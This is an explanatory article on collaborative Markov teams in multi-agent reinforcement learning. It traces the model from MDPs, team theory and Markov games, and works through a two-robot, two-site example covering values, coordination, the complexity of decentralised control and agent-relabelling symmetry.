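# Collaborative Markov teams: identical agents, a shared state and a team-level objective

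## Decision processes, teams and Markov games

A collaborative Markov team is a mathematical model of a group of interchangeable decision-makers, called agents, who act step by step in a shared environment and try to maximize the sum of their rewards. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several robots or programs can learn by trial and error to act alongside one another. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the model for N statistically identical agents who can communicate their states to one another. Fleets of warehouse robots are among its intended applications.

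The "team" in "Markov team" comes from economists of the 1950s who studied people with the same aim but different information. "Markov" comes from the mathematics of processes in which the present state is all one needs to predict the future. The Markov idea is easiest to see with a single agent.

### One agent

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel $P$ and a reward function $R$. At each time step the agent observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives a numerical reward $R(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached $s$, so the state has to contain everything relevant to the future. For a rolling robot, position alone is not enough, because where it will be a second from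 now also depends on its speed.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A stationary policy stays the same over time.

To compare policies one needs a score for a whole run. The usual score is the discounted return: add up the rewards, but first multiply the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 2, 0 and 5 before the run ends, the return is

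$$
\begin{aligned}
&2 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 5 \\
&= 2 + 0 + 4.05 = 6.05.
\end{aligned}
$$

Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the discount factor can be read as the probability that a run continues. If a run continues after each step with probability 0.9, it reaches the reward two steps ahead only 81 per cent of the time, so the expected contribution of that reward is the same 4.05. Discounting also keeps totals finite. An agent that earns 1 at every step for ever has an infinite undiscounted total, but a discounted return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. This problem does not arise when the run has a last step, so the definition in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes a last step, permits $\gamma = 1$.

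Transitions are random, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return, the average over all those possible runs, when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. The optimal value $V(s)$ is the highest that any policy achieves from $s$. A companion function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Each function determines the other:

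$$
Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).
$$

The example above illustrates the recursion. The second and third rewards alone give a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and $2 + 0.9 \times 4.5$ is again 6.05. Value iteration starts with a guess for $V$, computes the right-hand sides of the two equations, substitutes the results back in, and repeats. The guesses converge to the true values, and the agent then acts optimally by picking the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. This rule gives one definite action per state, so every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, which is not guaranteed when agents compete.

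### What goes wrong with two

An MDP models one decision-maker. Other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, a view that Littman called "solipsistic". For example, a delivery cart that has to pass through a narrow doorway gets through on half of its attempts if a second cart enters at the same moment half of the time. If the second cart learns to wait, the first cart's chance of getting through rises to one, although the doorway has not changed.

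Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the effect out for any number of agents. Take just two, who both see the state. If the second picks action $b$ with probability $\pi_2(b \mid s)$, the first agent experiences the transition probabilities

$$
\tilde{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_2(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).
$$

The transition kernel the first agent faces depends on the second agent's policy, so the first agent's decision process changes whenever the second agent learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity. At the level of the model, the solution is to represent every agent as a decision-maker. Economists and game theorists had both done this by 1955, with very different assumptions about the agents' goals.

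### Teams

Jacob Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, introduced the concept of a team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). His larger project was a scientific account of organisations that drew on the theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the new theory of communication. This was too much to take on at once, so he began with the team, a particularly simple kind of organisation. Radner and Marschak extended the work in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems* (1955), which led to Roy Radner's 1962 article in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*.

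Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, describes a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs, control different decision variables, and may act on different information. Some fact $x$ about the world is uncertain. Member $i$ observes only a signal $y_i$ about $x$ and uses a rule $d_i$ to choose an action $a_i = d_i(y_i)$. The team looks for the rules $d_1, \ldots, d_N$ that maximise the expected value of a single payoff $u(x, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$.

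Team decision problems are not trivial, even though no member has a reason to cheat. Airline reservations were an early application. In a simplified version, two offices can sell the last seat on a flight. Each has a customer with probability one half, independently of the other, and neither knows whether the other has one. A single sale earns the airline 10, but if both offices sell, it loses 6 through compensation and lost goodwill. If both sell whenever they can, the airline earns 10 half of the time and loses 6 a quarter of the time, for an average of 3.5. If only one office may sell, the average is 5, and no other pair of rules does better when each office knows only about its own customer. If the offices could telephone each other first, they would make exactly one sale whenever either had a customer, and the average would rise by 2.5 to 7.5.

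Much of team theory is about such costs, and about when rules that no single member can improve alone (person-by-person optimal rules) are also the best for the whole team. Radner's 1962 results are about static teams, whose members act once. There was already a separate literature on what happens when today's actions change tomorrow's situation.

### Markov games

Lloyd Shapley published "Stochastic games" in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players are in one of finitely many states and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the payoff, which one player wins and the other loses. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, the game also has a positive chance of stopping at every step, whatever the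 players do. This condition acts as a discount factor, because it ensures that the game ends after finitely many steps with probability 1 and that expected payoffs are finite. Shapley proved that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and he found a procedure for computing them. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Fink later proved that games with many players and separate rewards also have an equilibrium in such strategies, from which no player gains by deviating.

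Littman brought the model to machine learning in 1994 under the name "Markov game". In its general form there are $k$ agents, each with its own set of actions. The next state depends on the current state and every agent's action through the transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_k)$. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_k)$ and maximises its own expected discounted return. With $k = 1$ this is an MDP. Littman first thought of the Markov game as a generalisation of the MDP, but later wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the MDP is the restricted case, because value iteration was already known to converge for Shapley's games in 1953, four years before MDPs appeared. Littman also regretted not having used the older name.

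After the general definition, the 1994 paper deals only with two agents whose goals are diametrically opposed, and Littman warned that this makes it impossible to consider cooperation. The opposition changes the mathematics. Where an MDP has a plain maximum, the value of a state becomes

$$
V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o),
$$

where $o$ is the opponent's action. The agent looks for the probabilities over its own actions that do best against the most damaging reply. In rock, paper, scissors the answer is one third each, and any deterministic policy loses to an opponent who works it out. Littman tried the idea on a small soccer game played on a 4 × 5 grid. Some policies came from Q-learning, which estimates $Q$ from experience using the ordinary maximum, and others from a version with the minimax formula in its place. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger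 specifically to beat it. The two Q-learning policies won none of their games against their challengers. The two minimax policies won 35 and 37.5 per cent.

Khan and colleagues cite this work for the collaborative Markov team. It supports the "Markov" part by defining states, joint transitions and a reward for each agent. The shared objective has to come from another source, and their reference list includes neither Marschak nor Radner. This difference between Markov games and teams limits which results carry over. Minimax reasoning has no use in a team, because no agent is working against the others. Teams also avoid the difficulty of the general Markov game, in which rewards are neither opposed nor shared. In the retrospective, Littman doubted that this general case can be meaningfully solved at all.

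### Markov games with a common goal

Craig Boutilier joined the two traditions in 1996 with the multi-agent MDP. It is a Markov game in which all agents observe the state and all receive the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \ldots, a_N)$ is the joint action, the list of everybody's actions. With one reward for everyone there is no conflict, so one can imagine a single controller who picks the whole list. That controller faces an ordinary MDP with very many actions:

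$$
V(s) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s, \mathbf{a}).
$$

Value iteration therefore works, and some deterministic joint policy (a rule that fixes all agents' actions in each state) is optimal. But the controller is imaginary, so the agents have to reach the same choice separately. Two carts may do equally well if the first goes left and the second right, or the reverse. If each cart chooses between these plans on its own, both may go left. Boutilier's paper is largely about ways to prevent this, such as conventions fixed in advance. Size is also a problem, because $N$ agents with $m$ actions each have $m^N$ joint actions. In Bista's example, ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625.

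Carlos Guestrin attacked the size problem by breaking the reward into pieces. In the resulting collaborative MDP, which Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis took up in 2006, agent $i$ receives its own reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ and the global reward is the sum:

$$
R(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(s, \mathbf{a}).
$$

If two agents receive rewards of 3 and 1 in some step, both work for the total of 4. Boutilier's agents would each receive the 4. The best joint policy is the same either way, because the agents maximise the same quantity. But a single team reward does not show which agent produced it, a difficulty that Bista and others call credit assignment. Separate rewards give a learning algorithm at least some evidence of each agent's contribution. They can also reduce computation. When each $R_i$ depends on the actions of only a few agents, an algorithm can find a good joint action by passing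 partial results between those agents, without checking every combination of actions.

Khan and colleagues have the same kind of objective, a sum of individual rewards, and they add the demand that the agents be alike.

### The terms today

Current usage follows the game theorists' vocabulary more than the economists'. Bista uses "Markov game" as the general term, with a reward for each agent, and calls a game fully cooperative when $r_1 = r_2 = \cdots = r_N$, which is Boutilier's condition. When each agent in a cooperative group acts only on its own partial observations, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its agents have common interests but unequal knowledge, as in Marschak and Radner's starting point, and they act over many time steps.

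Researchers do not use these names consistently. The "cooperative Markov game" in *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026) has a shared team reward, but each agent acts on its own history of observations, so by Bista's definitions it is closer to a Dec-POMDP. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), which is about foraging robots, uses a "Markov Team Game" and scores a joint policy by its undiscounted average collective reward. The reward and observations in each paper's definition are a better guide than the label.

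The model closest to the collaborative Markov team is the homogeneous Markov game, which Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) defined in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*. Its agents have the same kinds of local state and action, and its transitions and joint reward are consistent under any relabelling of the agents. The last column of the table shows whether each model's definition requires identical agents. Models that do not require identical agents still allow them.

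| Model | Who receives which reward | What each agent observes | Must agents be identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | The only agent receives its own reward | The state | Only one agent |
| Team (Marschak, Radner) | All members share one payoff | Its own information, which may differ from the others' | No |
| Markov game, general form | Each agent receives its own reward and maximises its own return | The state | No |
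| Two-player zero-sum Markov game | One agent's gain is the other's loss | The state | No |
| Multi-agent MDP | All agents receive the same reward | The state | No |
| Collaborative MDP | Each agent receives its own reward; all maximise the sum | The state, of which it may need only a part | No |
| Dec-POMDP | All agents receive the same reward | Its own partial observations | No |
| Homogeneous Markov game | One joint reward for the team | The state, or its own observation of it | Yes |
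| Collaborative Markov team | Each agent receives its own reward; all maximise the sum | The states of all agents, through communication | Yes |

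## The parts of a collaborative Markov team

Khan and colleagues define the collaborative Markov team mostly with parts taken from MDPs and Markov games. The model's distinctive feature is that every agent has its own state, action and reward, and these are of the same kind for all agents. A two-robot example, small enough to solve by hand, illustrates each part.

### Two robots and two sites

Two robots work at two sites, Rich and Poor. At every step, each robot chooses to stay at its current site or move to the other. Moves always succeed and take effect at the start of the next step. A robot's earnings in a step depend on where both robots are at the start of that step. A robot alone at Rich earns 4, and a robot alone at Poor earns 1. Two robots at Rich earn 2 each, and two at Poor earn 0.5 each. The discount factor is 0.9, and the run never ends.

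Rich gives a reward of 4 per step and Poor gives 1, as long as at least one robot is there, and robots at the same site split the reward. The team receives 5 in a step when the robots are at different sites, 4 when both are at Rich and 1 when both are at Poor.

### Local states, actions and the team state

At time $t$, agent $n$ has a local state $s_{nt}$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ and picks an action $a_{nt}$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$. Both sets are the same for all $N$ agents. Stacking the local states in a fixed order, agent 1 first, gives the team state, and stacking the actions gives the joint action:

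$$
s_t = [s_{1t}; \ldots; s_{Nt}] \in \mathcal{S}^N, \qquad a_t = [a_{1t}; \ldots; a_{Nt}] \in \mathcal{A}^N.
$$

In the example, $\mathcal{S}$ = {Rich, Poor} and $\mathcal{A}$ = {stay, move}, so there are $2^2 = 4$ team states and 4 joint actions. (Rich, Poor) and (Poor, Rich) are different team states because robot 1 is at the better site in the first and robot 2 is in the second, although the team earns 5 in both.

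Agents in a collaborative Markov team have both a common state space and a shared state, but one can exist without the other. A common state space means that every agent's local state comes from the same set $\mathcal{S}$, much as every car in a fleet has a position, a speed and a fuel level. The cars can still be in different places and have no information about one another. A shared state is a single description of the situation, available to all the agents. Two robots with broken radios still have local states from the same set, but they share no state. A drone and a lorry that report to one dispatcher may share a state even though only the drone's local state includes an altitude.

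The team state has no separate place for information that belongs to no agent. In Khan and colleagues' navigation test, $N$ agents have to spread out over $N$ goals, and the rewards depend on the goals' positions. To fit the definition, every agent's local state has to include those positions, so the same information appears $N$ times. The same goes for the weather, which *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives as an example of a "common uncontrollable feature". The definition still works, but many team states become impossible. If each robot's local state recorded its site and whether it is raining, $\mathcal{S}$ would have 4 elements and $\mathcal{S}^2$ would have 16, but only 8 of those could occur because the robots cannot be in different weather.

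### The transition kernel

The kernel $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next team state, given the current team state and joint action. What happens to one agent may therefore depend on the states and actions of all the others. In the example, every probability is 0 or 1, so a table of next states is enough to specify the kernel.

| Team state (robot 1, robot 2) | Both stay | Only robot 1 moves | Only robot 2 moves | Both move |
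|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Rich, Rich) | (Rich, Rich) | (Poor, Rich) | (Rich, Poor) | (Poor, Poor) |
| (Rich, Poor) | (Rich, Poor) | (Poor, Poor) | (Rich, Rich) | (Poor, Rich) |
| (Poor, Rich) | (Poor, Rich) | (Rich, Rich) | (Poor, Poor) | (Rich, Poor) |
| (Poor, Poor) | (Poor, Poor) | (Rich, Poor) | (Poor, Rich) | (Rich, Rich) |

The robots never get in each other's way here. Each robot's next site depends only on its own site and its own action, so the kernel is a product of one small kernel per robot:

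$$
p(s' \mid s, a) = p_1(s'_1 \mid s_1, a_1)\; p_2(s'_2 \mid s_2, a_2).
$$

Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues call such a process transition independent in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*. Khan and colleagues require only that relabelling the agents leave the kernel unchanged, which is what they mean by "statistically identical". Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two identical rovers that push the same obstacle from opposite sides. These rovers meet Khan and colleagues' condition, although each rover's next position depends on both pushes.

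If the kernel has no product form, a table of it needs one number for every combination of team state, joint action and next team state. That is 64 numbers for two robots and $8^{10}$, just over a billion, for ten.

### The exchange of states

Before they act, the agents communicate their local states to one another. Each agent then knows the whole team state and chooses its action from it, at the same moment as the others. Its policy is a function from team states to actions,

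$$
\pi_n : \mathcal{S}^N \to \mathcal{A}, \qquad a_{nt} = \pi_n(s_t).
$$

In this notation a policy is deterministic, since it returns one action. Khan and colleagues' learning algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions, so in practice their policies are stochastic.

Messages in this model are instant and complete, and sending them carries no penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein allow for drawbacks, such as bandwidth use or the risk that competitors listen in, so each agent has to decide when a message is worth sending. They also show that when agents can communicate directly, exchanging local observations is enough for optimal control. Sending plans or proposals as well gains the agents nothing, so exchanging only states is not a weakness of Khan and colleagues' model.

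Agents exchange their states but do not announce their actions. Khan and colleagues write in their introduction that all agents "become aware of the actions of other agents", but this happens only indirectly, through the exchange of states. If robot 2 knows the team state and the deterministic policy that robot 1 follows, it can work out what robot 1 is about to do, but it cannot do so if robot 1 chooses its action at random.

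Because each agent knows the full team state, its policy must specify an action for every team state. In the example, a policy picks one of two actions in each of four team states, so each robot has $2^4 = 16$ deterministic policies and the pair has 256 joint policies. With a third robot, there are eight team states, 256 policies per robot and almost 17 million joint policies.

### The rewards

At each step agent $n$ collects its own reward $r_n(s_t, a_{nt})$, which depends on the team state and its own action. In the example, $r_1$ is 4 in (Rich, Poor) and 2 in (Rich, Rich), so robot 1's reward depends on where robot 2 is. It doesn't depend on robot 1's action in the same step, but it would if fuel use reduced the reward by 1 for every move. Robot 1 would then earn $4 - 1 = 3$ for moving away in (Rich, Poor).

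The reward $r_n$ does not depend on the other agents' actions, so it is narrower than the reward $R_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_k)$ of a general Markov game. Robot 2's choice can affect robot 1's reward only from the next step on, by changing the team state. No function $r_n(s_t, a_{nt})$ can directly express a reward for two robots lifting a crate at the same instant. But if each agent's local state also records its previous local state and action, the next team state shows who lifted, and the team can receive the reward one step late, divided by $\gamma$ to make up for the delay. This enlarges $\mathcal{S}$. Khan and colleagues' "Survival" test includes a bonus for attacking in a group, which seems to depend on what several agents do in the same step and so, strictly, to need this kind of bookkeeping.

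Agent $n$'s individual return adds up its discounted rewards from step 0 to a last step $T$:

$$
R_n = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_n(s_t, a_{nt}).
$$

The team aims to maximize the expected value of $R_1 + \cdots + R_N$, which is not always what a selfish agent would want. For simplicity, the example has no last step. With a discount factor of 0.9, ending the run at $T = 200$, the length Khan and colleagues use in their experiments, would change the values below by less than a ten-millionth.

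### One controller in place of N agents

A single controller can stand in for the agents here, as in the multi-agent MDP that Boutilier introduced in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. It would face an MDP with the $|\mathcal{S}|^N$ team states as its states and the $|\mathcal{A}|^N$ joint actions as its actions. Its reward would be the team's earnings in a step, $R(s,a) = \sum_n r_n(s, a_n)$. Summing first over time and then over agents gives the same total as the reverse, so the controller's return is the team return:

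$$
\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_n(s_t, a_{nt}) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).
$$

The agents can do whatever a deterministic controller can. The controller's rule assigns a list of $N$ actions to every team state. The $i$-th entry, as a function of the team state, is a policy $\pi_i$ for agent $i$, which the agent can carry out because it sees the whole team state. With an infinite horizon, the controller has an optimal rule that is stationary and deterministic, as in any MDP, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal for the team. The same holds with a finite horizon, except that the rule may also have to depend on time.

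Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, also treat the whole system as one large MDP. More recently, Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, call the controller a "meta-agent" and argue that when agents share both an objective and complete information, the boundaries between them do not affect the decision. Their examples are systems in which one operator sees everything, such as ride-hailing dispatch and the coordination of warehouse robots.

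For the two robots, the controller's MDP has four states and four actions. The two split states, (Rich, Poor) and (Poor, Rich), have the same value by symmetry. From any state the robots can reach a split state, (Rich, Rich) or (Poor, Poor) in one step, as the table of next states shows. So the best continuation is worth the same amount everywhere, and if $M$ is the largest of the three values, then

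$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\text{split}) &= 5 + 0.9\,M, \\
V(\text{Rich, Rich}) &= 4 + 0.9\,M, \\
V(\text{Poor, Poor}) &= 1 + 0.9\,M.
\end{aligned}
$$

The split states have the largest value, so $M = V(\text{split})$. Then $M = 5 + 0.9M$, which gives $M = 50$. The other values are $4 + 45 = 49$ from (Rich, Rich) and $1 + 45 = 46$ from (Poor, Poor). Starting with both robots at Poor instead of split lowers the value by only 4, because one move takes the team to a split state.

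The next table gives $Q(s,a)$, the expected team return when the robots take a joint action once and act optimally afterwards.

| Team state | Both stay | Only robot 1 moves | Only robot 2 moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Rich, Rich) | 48.1 | **49** | **49** | 45.4 |
| (Rich, Poor) | **50** | 46.4 | 49.1 | **50** |
| (Poor, Rich) | **50** | 49.1 | 46.4 | **50** |
| (Poor, Poor) | 42.4 | **46** | **46** | 45.1 |

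Value iteration gives the same values without using symmetry. Starting from zero, the first sweep gives 5, 4 and 1 for the three kinds of state, and the second gives 9.5, 8.5 and 5.5. After $k$ sweeps every value is $50 \times 0.9^k$ too low, so it takes 44 sweeps to get every value within 0.5 of the correct one. But the differences between states are correct after the first sweep, so one sweep is enough to identify the best joint actions.

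Every row has two best entries, so an optimal deterministic joint policy can choose either of two joint actions in each of the four states. This makes 16 of the 256 joint policies optimal. Without a controller, the robots face the same problem as the two carts that both go left. In (Rich, Rich) exactly one robot should move, but they may disagree about which. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies this as the limit of the reduction. The reduction preserves the optimal value, but separate agents still need a tie-breaking convention or a shared random seed.

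Randomness widens the gap. A controller can toss one coin to decide which robot moves. Two robots that each toss their own coin cannot reproduce this, because both will move a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by having the meta-agent first choose a common plan, then choose each agent's action given that plan. In the example, the plan could name the robot that moves.

The size of the MDP is a more basic obstacle. Planning takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but both numbers are exponential in $N$. Twenty robots at the two sites have about a million team states and a million joint actions, so there are about $10^{12}$ state-action pairs to evaluate.

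### Without the exchange

Without radios, each robot sees only its own site, and the model becomes a Dec-POMDP. More exactly, it becomes the special case that Bernstein, Givan and colleagues call a Dec-MDP in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, because the agents' combined observations would still determine the state, though no agent has access to all of them. An agent's policy is now a rule that maps the sequence of its own observations so far to an action. It needs the whole sequence because old observations may contain clues about the other agents. For example, a rover whose push has just failed has reason to suspect that another rover is pushing from the far side.

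How much does the team lose? Suppose that each robot starts at Rich or Poor with probability one half, independently of the other, and learns its earnings only when the run is over. The second condition matters, since a robot that saw itself earn 2 at Rich would know that it had company. With radios the expected team return is the average of the four values:

$$
\frac{50 + 50 + 49 + 46}{4} = 48.75.
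$$

Without radios it is also 48.75. The robots agree beforehand that robot 1 will go to Rich and robot 2 to Poor, so each needs to know only its own location. After one step they are at different sites and stay there. If robot 1 starts at Poor and robot 2 at Rich, both move unnecessarily, but moving doesn't reduce the reward.

If every move subtracted 1 from the team's reward, the needless swap would lower the return. With radios, one robot moves when both start at the same site, which happens half of the time, so the robots average 0.5 moves and a return of 48.25. Otherwise, each robot starts at the wrong site half of the time and has to move, so they average one move and a return of 47.75, the best they can do without radios. Exchanging states would then raise the average return by 0.5.

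Shared information is worth more when agents face a larger penalty for failing to coordinate. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each receive a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they enter different doors. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. When the penalty is 2, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, and they average 5.36. When it is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so although the signals are just as accurate, the rescuers do best to ignore them and always enter the same fixed door, for an average of 0.

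### Why it becomes so much harder to plan

Removing the exchange makes planning computationally harder than one would expect from these small numbers. Bernstein and colleagues (2002) studied the question "is there a policy that earns at least $K$ within $T$ steps?", with $T$ smaller than the number of states. For an MDP, this question is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that it belongs to P and is as hard as any problem in it. For a Dec-MDP or a Dec-POMDP, they proved that the question is complete for NEXP, even with only two agents. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer could confirm in exponential time if given the right solution, which may itself be exponentially long.

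NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can exist for these problems. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as is commonly assumed, then the worst cases take more than exponential time. In all of these results, the input size is the size of the joint tables, which already grows exponentially in $N$, as described in the last subsection. Decentralisation adds further computation on top of that growth.

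The problems are in NEXP because policies depend on histories. With two possible observations per step, an agent that has made $t$ observations may have any of $2^t$ histories, and its policy needs an entry for each. Writing out such a table and calculating the reward it yields takes exponential time, and trying all tables takes much longer. Garrido-Merchán counts 16,384 joint policies for two agents with two actions and two observations per step over three steps. The same formula gives about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ over five steps. With the exchange, working backwards from the last step would take the two-site robots 16 evaluations per step, or 80 in all.

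The other half of the proof rules out a clever shortcut, using a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can cover an $n \times n$ board, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours and a particular tile in the corner. The number $n$ is written in binary, so about 20 digits describe a board with a trillion squares. The argument is easiest to follow in the earlier version for Dec-POMDPs, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman published under the same title in 2000. They turn any such puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team receives −1 if the agents name different tiles for the same square, forbidden neighbours for adjacent squares, or the wrong tile for the corner. Otherwise it receives 0.

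The agents can be sure of 0 only if both answer from the same valid tiling. Agent 1 does not know which square agent 2 was asked about, so its answer has to fit agent 2's answer for every square agent 2 might have. Finding a perfect joint policy therefore amounts to solving the puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their squares, the problem would be easy, because they could pick two compatible tiles for each question, and their answers to different questions would not have to fit together into a tiling.

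In this version some facts about the state are hidden from both agents, which a Dec-MDP forbids. The 2000 paper could prove hardness for Dec-MDPs only by adding a third agent that observes everything but cannot act. The 2002 proof needs only two agents. In that proof, the agents repeat their squares back after answering, so the environment can work out how the squares relate without hiding any information, and false reports are penalised through spot checks on bits that the agents cannot predict. This stronger result applies to a collaborative Markov team without communication, where the local states together always determine the team state. Requiring the agents to be identical does not make the problem easier, because a local state can include a role, "first" or "second", and a kernel that ignores the agents' labels can still treat the two roles differently.

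A single agent that cannot see the state can replace its history with a belief, a probability for each possible state. With two agents, this is not enough, because what happens next also depends on the other agent, which acts on a history the first has not seen. The first agent therefore needs beliefs about the other's history, and about the other's beliefs about the first's history, and so on without end.

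These are worst cases, and some families of problems are much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein study two robots that try to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position, cannot see the other, and sometimes fails to move. Neither affects the other's movements or observations. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that in such problems an agent can act optimally using only its current local state and the time. A policy then fits in a table of modest size, and computing the expected reward of a pair of tables takes polynomial time, so the problem drops from NEXP to NP.

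The two-site example without radios is of this type because only its moves are independent, not its rewards. Becker and colleagues considered the same combination for a pair of Mars rovers whose measurements may duplicate each other. Their algorithm uses the fact that one rover's plan affects the other's best plan only through the probabilities of a few events, such as taking a photograph at site 4. It finds every plan for one rover that is best for some values of these probabilities, finds the other rover's best reply to each, and keeps the best pair.

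### Conventions in learned policies

Learning algorithms often do well on tasks that researchers describe as Dec-POMDPs, despite the theoretical difficulty of such problems. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that in many cases the agents have learned a convention, which is simpler than reasoning about what the others know and makes that reasoning unnecessary.

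Their main experiment is a guessing game for four agents. At each step, an agent sees the last actions of its two neighbours, chooses an action, and predicts what the other three are choosing. All four receive the same reward, which depends on how accurate the predictions are. Agents with memory scored 9.97 and agents without memory scored 9.59. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 or 9.23 depending on the type of network. Blind agents cannot infer anything about the others during a game, so they must have learned in training to choose actions that are easy to guess.

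The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent. Finally, they trained agents from scratch alongside two partners that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point, so that no prior agreement could work. Agents with memory learned to follow the cycles, those without it did worse, and the blind ones failed. Because the networks could use observations and memory when the task required it, Tessera and colleagues conclude that the fault lies with the tasks.

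It is less clear how far this extends beyond the guessing game, which the researchers built themselves and which makes conventions unusually easy to find. Their evidence from established benchmarks comes from a small sample and is mixed. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other clues, memory brought no advantage, but the agents did use what they observed. In MABrax, where several agents each control part of one robot's body, agents without memory did better than those with it. None of this conflicts with the NEXP result, which concerns the hardest cases, so any particular task can still be easy.

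The two-site example is an easy case. The rule "robot 1 to Rich, robot 2 to Poor" earns as much as a full exchange of states would, and a robot that follows it can ignore its partner. The rule is also brittle in the way Tessera and colleagues describe. If a second pair of robots has settled on the opposite assignment, and robot 1 from the first pair is teamed with robot 2 from the second, both will go to Rich and stay there. If they also start there, they will earn 4 at every step, or 40 over the run, compared with 49 for a matched pair. Without radios or a view of their earnings, neither robot will find out why they are earning less.

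## Transition rules that do not depend on which agent is which

The numbers 1 and 2 are only names for the two robots. If someone swapped the names everywhere, in the list of sites, the list of actions and the list of next sites, the rules of the example would read exactly as before. This is the condition that Khan and colleagues place on the kernel of every collaborative Markov team. In symbols, it is

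$$
p(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = p(s' \mid s, a)
$$

for all team states $s$ and $s'$, all joint actions $a$ and every relabelling $M$. A relabelling reorders a list that has one entry per agent, and here it reorders all three lists in the same way. For $N$ agents there are $N!$ relabellings, including the one that changes nothing.

### Swapping the two robots

With two robots, the swap is the only relabelling that changes anything. The example has 16 combinations of team state and joint action. In four of them, the robots are at the same site and take the same action. The swap leaves these four unchanged, and it also leaves the next state unchanged because both robots end up at the same site. The swap groups the other 12 into six pairs.

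| Team state | Who moves | Next team state | Swapped team state | Who moves | Next team state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Rich, Rich) | Robot 1 | (Poor, Rich) | (Rich, Rich) | Robot 2 | (Rich, Poor) |
| (Poor, Poor) | Robot 1 | (Rich, Poor) | (Poor, Poor) | Robot 2 | (Poor, Rich) |
| (Rich, Poor) | Neither | (Rich, Poor) | (Poor, Rich) | Neither | (Poor, Rich) |
| (Rich, Poor) | Both | (Poor, Rich) | (Poor, Rich) | Both | (Rich, Poor) |
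| (Rich, Poor) | Robot 1 | (Poor, Poor) | (Poor, Rich) | Robot 2 | (Poor, Poor) |
| (Rich, Poor) | Robot 2 | (Rich, Rich) | (Poor, Rich) | Robot 1 | (Rich, Rich) |

In every row, the last entry is the third with its two sites exchanged, so the kernel passes the symmetry check. The check requires swapping the actions along with the states, because a move by robot 1 leads from (Rich, Poor) to (Poor, Poor) but from (Poor, Rich) to (Rich, Rich).

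Now suppose robot 1 has a worn wheel and half of its moves fail. From (Rich, Poor), a move by robot 1 alone leads to (Poor, Poor) with probability one half. In the swapped case, a move by robot 2 alone from (Poor, Rich) leads to (Poor, Poor) with certainty. A single mismatch like this breaks the condition.

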